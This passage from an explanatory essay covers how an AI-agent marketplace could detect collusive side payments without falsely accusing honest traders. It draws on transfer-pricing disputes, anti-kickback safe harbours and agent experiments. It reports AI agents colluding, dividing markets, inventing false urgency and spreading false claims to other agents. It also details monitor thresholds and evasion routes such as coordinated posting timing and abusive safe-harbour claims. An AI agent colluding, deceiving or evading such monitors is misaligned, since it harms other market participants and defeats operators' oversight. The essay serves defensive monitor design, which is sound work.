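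The appeals court sent the case back with a list of facts to establish, including the size of the subsidiary's risk of having to pay for faulty devices. The IRS's expert put that risk at about $25 million, and Medtronic's put it at $220 million to $235 million. Four past recalls had cost between $117 million and $324 million. The Tax Court had never settled on a figure, and without one, no one could say how much extra profit the subsidiary deserved for taking the risk.

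Another was whether Medtronic could have made the products at a different plant, and what that would have cost. This matters because independent companies accept a deal only if they have no better alternative. The same reasoning can explain A's $18 clearance sale, since A's only alternative was to let the credits expire. A monitor that compared A's price only with sales of credits that had months left would repeat Medtronic's mistake with Pacesetter by treating two different goods as the same.

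In November 2025, the appeals court refused to reconsider its decision (Bloomberg Law, *Court Denies Medtronic Bid to Rethink Transfer Pricing Case*, 2025). In March 2026, the two sides were exploring a settlement that would avoid a third trial (Moses, *Medtronic, IRS Pursuing Settlement In Transfer Pricing Case*, 2026).

Like Medtronic, Meta has complained of repeated valuations. According to Law360's *Meta Says IRS Seeks 'Do-Over' Of Facebook Case*, Meta argues that the IRS is using a new method to value technology that the Tax Court had already valued in a 2025 decision. US rules do allow some later adjustments.

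These cases are unusually hard because companies are more likely to go to court when a lot of money depends on a judgement that could go either way. Most internal prices never reach court. A monitor might judge the price of computing credits quite well, since they are more like pumps than like 1,800 patents. A dataset that only one agent owns is more like Medtronic's technology. The Tax Court had two trials, expert witnesses and the company's accounts, and its two rulings still put Puerto Rico's share of the profit almost 15 percentage points apart. A monitor that had to price such a dataset in a fraction of a second would probably do worse.

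### When two countries tax the same profit

Correcting a transfer price in one country doesn't change it in the other. When the authority raises the price of the pump from $85 to $100, the parent owes tax on another $15 of profit, but the subsidiary has already paid tax on the same $15 abroad. The group now pays $15.50 in tax per pump, more than the $14 it would have paid if it had charged $100 from the start. Under a tax treaty, it can ask the two governments to resolve the conflict through a mutual agreement procedure.

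OECD's *Mutual Agreement Procedure Statistics* reports that companies opened 1,236 transfer-pricing cases of this kind in 2025. Governments had 3,123 open at the end of the year, excluding fewer than a hundred much older ones, and the average case took 30 months. Transfer-pricing cases in the United States took longer, averaging about 40 months in 2024, up from 28.5 the year before, according to EY's *OECD's 2024 Mutual Agreement Procedure statistics show increase in US cases closed* (2025).

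Most transfer-pricing cases end in agreement. The accounting firm BDO reports that double taxation was fully removed in 75.7% of the cases that closed in 2024, up from 71% in 2023, and that another 12.5% ended in partial relief or relief under a country's own law. According to the OECD's *Tax certainty* (2025), 76% of treaty disputes of all types were fully resolved and only 4% closed without agreement.

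Two countries can remove double taxation even when the original correction was justified, so the figures don't show that three-quarters of the corrections were mistakes. In the pump example, the first country could withdraw its correction and go back to $85, the second could accept $100 and refund the tax on $15, or the two could agree on $93. All three outcomes would remove the double taxation, but only the first would mean that the authority had been wrong to object at all. The figures also don't give a false-positive rate, because they leave out honest prices that no authority questioned and wrong corrections that companies paid without disputing them.

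The delay in resolving a dispute is easier to compare with a platform's. A large company can wait 30 months for a refund, but an agent selling credits that expire on Friday can't. Agreeing on a pricing method beforehand is also slow. Tax authorities took an average of 40 months to grant such agreements in 2025, according to the OECD's *Advance Pricing Arrangement Statistics*. Disputing a $20 trade has to cost almost nothing, or an honest agent will give up.

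### What happened to investment

Transfer-pricing rules can also change how much companies invest and where. De Mooij and Liu (2018), in *At a Cost*, used data from 27 countries between 2006 and 2014 to compare multinationals' local affiliates with purely domestic companies, which have no foreign affiliates to trade with. In countries that introduced such rules during that period, multinationals' affiliates then reduced their investment by more than 11%. The effect was like raising the corporate tax rate by almost a quarter, for instance from 20% to nearly 25%.

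The multinational groups' total investment didn't fall significantly. De Mooij and Liu conclude that the groups most likely moved the investment to affiliates in other countries. That is plausible, but a small overall loss would be hard to detect among ordinary year-to-year changes. If an affiliate makes a tenth of its group's investment, an 11% cut reduces the group's total by only about 1%. Even if total investment didn't fall, moving a factory may be costly if the group had originally chosen the best place for it.

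The 11% estimate also combines chilling with another effect. Part of the fall may have come from companies that feared a wrongful correction or the cost of defending an honest price. But a multinational that had been moving profit abroad would also find the country less attractive once it had to stop. In the pump example, a transfer price of $85 saves the group $2.25 in tax per pump, and some investments might be worthwhile only with that saving. Only the first effect harms companies that price their sales honestly, and the estimate doesn't show how much of the fall it caused.

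There is also evidence that the rules reduce profit shifting. In 2010, France began to require multinationals to document their internal prices and show that unrelated companies would have agreed to similar ones. The groups that had to comply then moved less profit out of France, but they also invested less there. They cut investment at their low-tax affiliates abroad too, which suggests they didn't simply move investment from France to other countries. Those affiliates may have become less useful once it was harder to shift profit to them.

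A platform operator would have the same trouble interpreting a fall in trade after it started monitoring prices. Some of the missing trades would have been bribes, and others might have moved to another platform, so the fall alone wouldn't show how much honest exchange the monitoring had prevented.

### Related companies and unrelated agents

A multinational owns both the buyer and the seller, so before tax it doesn't matter to the group whether the pump costs $85 or $100. Any difference in tax rates gives it a reason to prefer one price to another. Unrelated agents normally have opposing interests in the price, because each dollar off is a dollar the seller loses. When a seller accepts much less than usual, the cause could be an expiry date, poor bargaining or a bribe. Most pairs of agents have no collusive deal to pay for, whereas every multinational with subsidiaries in high-tax and low-tax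 countries could gain from moving profit. Tax authorities may therefore face a much higher base rate of manipulated prices, and the flags from a test that is tolerable for them could be wrong far more often on a platform.

A tax authority and a monitor also need to prove different things. A tax authority can correct a price without deciding why the company chose it, because US law allows a correction simply to make each company's income clear. The judges in Medtronic's case were dividing profit, and none of the four valuations depended on whether the company had meant to avoid tax. A side payment is defined by its purpose, so a monitor that proved $18 was too low would still have to show that A was paying B for something else.

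A platform could avoid that question by copying the tax remedy and correcting the price instead of punishing anyone. If A's $18 sale was a bribe, raising the price to $30 would take back B's $12 fee. If it was an honest clearance sale, A would get $12 it hadn't asked for, and B would have saved nothing by choosing A's credits over C's. Once buyers expected such corrections, sellers could no longer attract them with a clearance price, and more credits would expire unused.

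The operator has some advantages over a tax authority. The IRS relied on five comparable companies to value Medtronic's licences, but a platform with 100,000 trades a month may have thousands of recent sales of similar credits. It can also record bids, messages and stocks of credits at the time of each sale, while tax authorities and courts often have to reconstruct events years later. A may give a false reason for a discount, just as the agents Pan and colleagues studied invented urgency. If the platform issues the credits or can check with the issuer, it can look up the expiry date instead of relying on A's word.

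## How can a monitor make fewer false accusations without missing more?

Raising the threshold reduces false accusations but lets more bribes through. An operator can reduce both errors only with evidence beyond the price, or with rules that make bribes easier to distinguish from honest trades. Researchers have tried few of these remedies on AI agents, so most of the figures below are calculations for the example platform.

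### Did the payment depend on the auction?

A side payment buys conduct somewhere else, so the best evidence of one is a link between the payment and that conduct. Suppose A has sold credits to B 40 times. In 10 of those sales, B also stayed out of an auction that A won, and A charged 20% less on average than in the other 30. If honest prices have a standard deviation of 20%, chance alone would produce a discount that large about three times in 1,000.

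Unlike pooling trades, this comparison still works when the benchmark is wrong. If A's credits run on slow machines, or its agent bargains badly, all 40 prices will be low and the gap between the two groups won't change. But the method needs a long sales history. At a 5% false-positive rate, it would detect 86% of such arrangements from 40 sales but only 61% from 20, and it can't detect a bribe that A pays only once.

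An honest pair can also show a link between A's discounts and B's decisions not to bid. In a slow month, B may find few jobs worth bidding for, while A has more unused credits to sell off at a discount. The monitor should therefore check what A charged other buyers at the time. If they got the same discount, A wasn't using it to pay B for staying out.

The monitor has to check both whether a payment is linked to what the recipient did and whether an outsider lost. A link alone doesn't prove collusion, because an agent that sells its place in a queue is also paid for what it does. In the earlier auction, B's absence raised the buyer's price from about $110 to $140, but the buyer would have lost nothing if other agents had bid and kept the price at $110. A loss alone doesn't prove collusion either, because C loses a sale whenever B buys A's clearance credits.

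Colluders can supply evidence of the link themselves. Idowu and colleagues suggest immunity for the first agent that reports a scheme and hands over its logs. Offers of immunity have helped break up human cartels. For example, the truck maker MAN escaped a European fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel it belonged to. But an agent might invent a report to harm a competitor, so the operator should treat an unverified report as weak evidence.

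### A second check before any penalty

Idowu and colleagues propose graded responses, in which a weak flag leads only to closer scrutiny. The platform's monitor, with its threshold at a 33% discount, flags 5,431 trades a month, and 8% of them are bribes. Suppose the operator takes no action against anyone based on a flag alone, but checks each flagged trade for a link to an auction. If 90% of the bribes and 5% of the honest trades fail that check, precision rises to 62%.

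| Method | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | Bribes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price alone, 33% discount | 456 | 4,975 | 8% | 44 |
| Price alone, 52% discount | 332 | 498 | 40% | 168 |
| 33% discount, then an independent check | 410 | 249 | 62% | 90 |
| 33% discount, then a check that 20% of honest trades fail | 410 | 995 | 29% | 90 |

The independent check catches more bribes than the 52% threshold and makes half as many false accusations. The last row shows what happens if the two checks tend to make the same mistakes.

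The benefit also depends on what the check costs. If checking a trade costs $1, the total cost of checks, wrongly blocked trades and missed bribes would be about $11,200 a month, slightly more than the $10,800 for the best single threshold. If it costs 10 cents, the total would be $6,300. So the operator would want software to do most of the checking, and people to look only at the 660 or so trades that fail both tests.

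*Data-Driven Contract Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Collusion Detection* (Aguiar, Venkitasubramaniam and Gupta, 2021) presents a model in which an operator also requires two signs before punishing anyone. The operator pays two agents for work and sees only their output. The more productive agent can pay the other to do nothing, much as A might pay B to stay out. The operator averages each agent's output over many rounds and cuts their pay only if both averages are too far from the level expected from honest work.

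The chance of wrongly flagging an agent falls exponentially with the number of rounds. If luck can move output by up to half a unit either way, and the operator tolerates an average error of a quarter of a unit, that chance is at most 16% after 20 rounds and 0.4% after 50. But this model assumes the operator knows exactly what an honest agent would produce, and a platform usually doesn't.

### Tests that honest bidders almost always pass

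*Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) calls a test "asymptotically safe" if a firm that competes honestly will pass it with a probability that approaches 100% as the data grow, whatever its costs and whatever the other firms do.

One such test comes from Japanese public procurement. In *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2022) found that losing bids were rarely just above the winning bid. A competitive firm that won this way could have bid higher with little risk of losing. Extreme forms of the pattern are therefore inconsistent with competition, whatever the bidders know about each other.

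A less careful test can help a cartel. Suppose two firms with no costs bid for jobs worth $100 to the buyer. If both bid $100, each wins half the time. Either could bid $99 and be certain to win, but its rival would then start a price war. If the firms care less than half as much about the next job as about this one, undercutting still pays and the cartel collapses. Now suppose a monitor penalises both firms whenever the winning bid drops sharply. The price war would trigger the penalty, which deters both firms from undercutting and makes the cartel stable.

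Ortner and colleagues prove that safe tests avoid this problem when applied to each firm separately, because a firm that leaves the cartel and competes will pass. But their tests examine bids, and a safe test for side payments would be harder to design because an honest seller with expiring stock might accept almost any price. No discount is therefore large enough to rule out an innocent reason.

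### Random audits

Idowu and colleagues recommend auditing some agents at random as well as those the monitor flags, because agents can't avoid a random audit by learning the monitor's threshold. Audits can also measure the monitor's errors. If the operator picks 300 of the 5,431 flagged trades at random and investigates each one until it knows whether the trade involved a bribe, it will find about 25 bribes. Since nearly all the platform's trades are honest, this is enough to estimate that the false-positive rate is between about 4.8% and 5.2%.

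Missed bribes are much harder to count because only one in 2,100 of the trades that the monitor passes is a bribe. Auditing 1,000 of those trades would probably find one or none. The operator could use test agents to plant bribes and count how many the monitor catches, but this would measure detection only for the kinds of bribe the operator had thought of.

Complaints are a poor substitute for a random sample. In the structuring seizures, only one of the 252 owners with apparently legal money fought to a judgment. The audits also have to continue. Mohsin and Rahman found that a threshold set to guarantee a low false-positive rate lost that guarantee when they reworded the agents' prompts. A new model or product could also void that guarantee on a platform.

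If each audit cost $20, auditing the sample of 300 would cost $6,000. Auditing 1% of all trades would cost $20,000 a month, but with a $3,000 penalty it would deter the two bidders who stand to gain $30, without any price threshold. If the audits were accurate, honest agents would face only some lost time and inconvenience.

### Declaring a discount

Honest sellers could also make themselves easier to recognise by declaring their discounts. American health care has used such a system for decades. The Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime to knowingly pay someone for ordering goods or services covered by federal programmes such as Medicare. Read literally, it could forbid an ordinary discount, since a lower price rewards the buyer for buying. The law therefore exempts properly disclosed discounts, and regulators have set out the conditions in a "safe harbour". Roughly, the seller must show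 the discount on the invoice and tell the buyer of its duty to report the discount, and a hospital that reports its costs to the government must include the discount.

The safe harbour generally excludes deals in which a seller supplies one product cheaply to win an order for a different one. A platform would need a similar exclusion, because a disguised side payment is a benefit in one deal that rewards conduct in another. A discount outside the safe harbour isn't automatically illegal, and a platform likewise shouldn't assume that an undeclared discount is a bribe.

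In 2020 the health department's inspector general added safe harbours for coordinated care, partly because fear of the statute could discourage useful cooperation. A hospital might give a clinic software to follow up discharged patients. One of the new rules covers help in kind but not cash, and under it the parties must put the terms in writing and monitor the results, and the recipient must pay at least 15% of the cost. Providers that accept more of the financial risk of patients' care face fewer conditions. The rules show that regulators can define lawful transfers in some detail, but not how many honest deals go ahead because of them or how many kickbacks escape detection.

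Colluders can abuse a safe harbour, and a modest amount of abuse would cancel its benefit. Suppose four-fifths of the honest sellers flagged at the 33% threshold could prove a good reason, such as an expiry date. False flags would fall from 4,975 to 995. If a fifth of the bribers also had credits that were about to expire, correct flags would fall from 456 to 365. The operator could do slightly better by raising the threshold to 47% instead, which gives 375 correct flags and the same 995 false ones. If only one briber in 20 could find a valid reason, the monitor would still catch 433 bribers, and the safe harbour would be worth having.

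Reasons that the platform can check are much more useful than explanations it can't. In one test by Nakamura and colleagues, colluding agents spread false claims about when another agent was available, and their targets believed the claims in 8 of 40 cases. When the targets could also see a reliable record of the truth, they believed none of the 40.

Disclosure also exposes business secrets. A seller may not want competitors to know its stock, its best customers or how badly it needs cash. Publishing prices can also help a cartel check that its members are keeping their promises. The operator could limit both problems by keeping the declarations private. Firms may still object to a monitor reading their agents' messages, which are the most revealing evidence. Nakamura and colleagues had a model read a pair's private channel and report any collusion to the whole team, which cut the pair's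 average advantage from 3.8 to 0.4 on their scale. They had told every pair to collude, so this test doesn't show how often the model would have reported an honest pair.

### Approving a pricing rule in advance

Under an advance pricing agreement, a tax authority accepts a multinational's pricing method before the company uses it. If the company then follows the method and reports its facts truthfully, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) won't reopen the choice of method. According to the *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2026), companies filed 178 complete applications in 2025 and withdrew 10, while the IRS concluded 110 agreements and cancelled none. The median agreement took 41.6 months, or 45.9 for companies that weren't renewing an earlier one. At the end of the year, 622 applications were waiting, more than five years' work at the 2025 pace.

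The IRS had concluded 142 agreements the year before. EY's *Annual APA report for 2025 indicates significant APA demand* (2026) suggests that cuts to staff and budgets contributed to the drop in agreements. Since 1991, companies have reached about eight agreements for every application they withdrew. That is a good record, but companies with doubtful prices may never apply.

Each agreement approves a method for an average of six years, and a platform could approve a rule that covers thousands of sales. For example, A might register a 40% discount for any buyer on credits that expire in less than a week. Software could check each $18 sale against that rule almost instantly. A must commit to the rule before it knows who will bid in an auction, so the discount can't depend on whether B stays out.

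A could still write a rule that only B would meet, such as a discount on orders of exactly 37 credits placed at three in the morning, so the operator should approve only rules that many buyers can use. Advance approval would help little with gifts or one-off sales like the broken bicycle in Project Deal.

### Appeals and compensation

In the earlier example, an operator that lost only its commission on each wrongly blocked trade set its threshold at 35%, at a total cost of $23,400 a month. If it also had to pay the agents $4.80 for each honest trade it blocked, it would bear the full $5 loss, and its cheapest threshold would rise to 56%. It would then wrongly block about 250 trades a month instead of 4,200, and the total cost would fall to $11,800. Adding a $30 fine for each missed bribe would lower the threshold to 50% and the total cost to its minimum of $10,800.

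Compensation is more precise than a fee on every report, because the operator pays only for its mistakes. But someone has to find out which flags were mistakes. If only half of the wrongly blocked agents appeal, each would have to receive $9.60 to give the operator the same incentive. An agent with only $1 to gain from a trade would then profit from being blocked, and might stage odd but honest trades to collect the compensation. Colluders would also appeal, and some would be compensated.

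Appeals are also slow compared with trades between machines, so the operator could let a suspicious sale go ahead and require B to deposit the $12 it saved. B could then use the credits before Friday and get the money back if the sale proved honest. This avoids most of the harm of a delay, though a small firm short of cash might prefer to buy elsewhere.

Idowu and colleagues warn that people can't review millions of interactions a day. At three minutes each, the platform's 5,431 flags would occupy about two employees. A platform with a million trades a day and the same share of flags would need about 500 employees. Human review is therefore practical only for appeals and for the trades that fail every automated check.

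### Auctions that leave less to pay for

Changing the auction can reduce false positives in a different market, because less monitoring is needed to deter collusion when the gain from it is smaller. In the earlier auction, the two bidders could gain $30 between them if one stayed out. If the buyer lowers its limit from $140 to $115, they can gain only $5. With a $100 penalty, the monitor then needs to detect 5% of small bribes instead of 30%, and its false-positive rate can fall from 6.4% to 0.4%. But if every agent's costs turn out to be above $115, no one will do the job.

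Secrecy can make a side payment less reliable. Idowu and colleagues recommend sealed bids, which let a cartel member undercut the others before they can react. If the platform also hides the names of losing bidders, A may never learn whether B took its money and bid anyway. The operator can still keep the full record for its own screening.

The platform could also make it hard to direct a discount to a particular rival. If A had to offer its clearance credits to everyone at $18, an honest sale could still go ahead, but A couldn't be sure B would get the discount. Colluders might get around this by agreeing on the exact second to post and accept the offer. The rule would also prevent discounts for regular customers, so an operator might apply it only to trades between agents that bid in the same auctions.

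### Published penalties in a simulated market

One experiment has tested a complete system of rules and penalties on AI agents. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), language models ran two firms that each decided how much of two products to make. The firms could collude by taking one product each. A public "governance graph" listed the states a firm could be in and the events that moved it between them. A firm could go from active to warned, fined and finally suspended, and could return to good standing by competing again. Fines ranged from 35% to 100% of a round's profit. Software looked for signs of collusion and applied the penalties.

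Without rules, the firms divided the market severely in 50% of 90 runs. A written ban on collusion lowered this only to 44%, but the governance graph lowered it to 5.6%. The software issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, but only 12 suspensions. It refused 244 other requests for suspension because the signs of coordination hadn't lasted long enough.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues chose thresholds meant to keep false positives low and avoid discouraging competition, but they report no false-positive rate and didn't measure lost honest trade. The software warned or penalised a firm in 81 of the experiment's 90 runs, and 43 runs showed only mild signs of collusion overall, so at least 34 runs had both. The early warnings may have stopped collusion in those runs, or some may have gone to firms that were competing.

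Some specialisation in such a market is honest. If one firm can make the two products for $40 and $50 and its rival's costs are the reverse, ordinary competition gives each firm about 64% of the sales of the product it makes more cheaply. Total profits fell by 16% under the governance graph, but that figure includes fines and lost collusive gains as well as any honest business the firms gave up. The firms had no way to pay each other, so the results don't show whether the software can tell a bribe from a discount.
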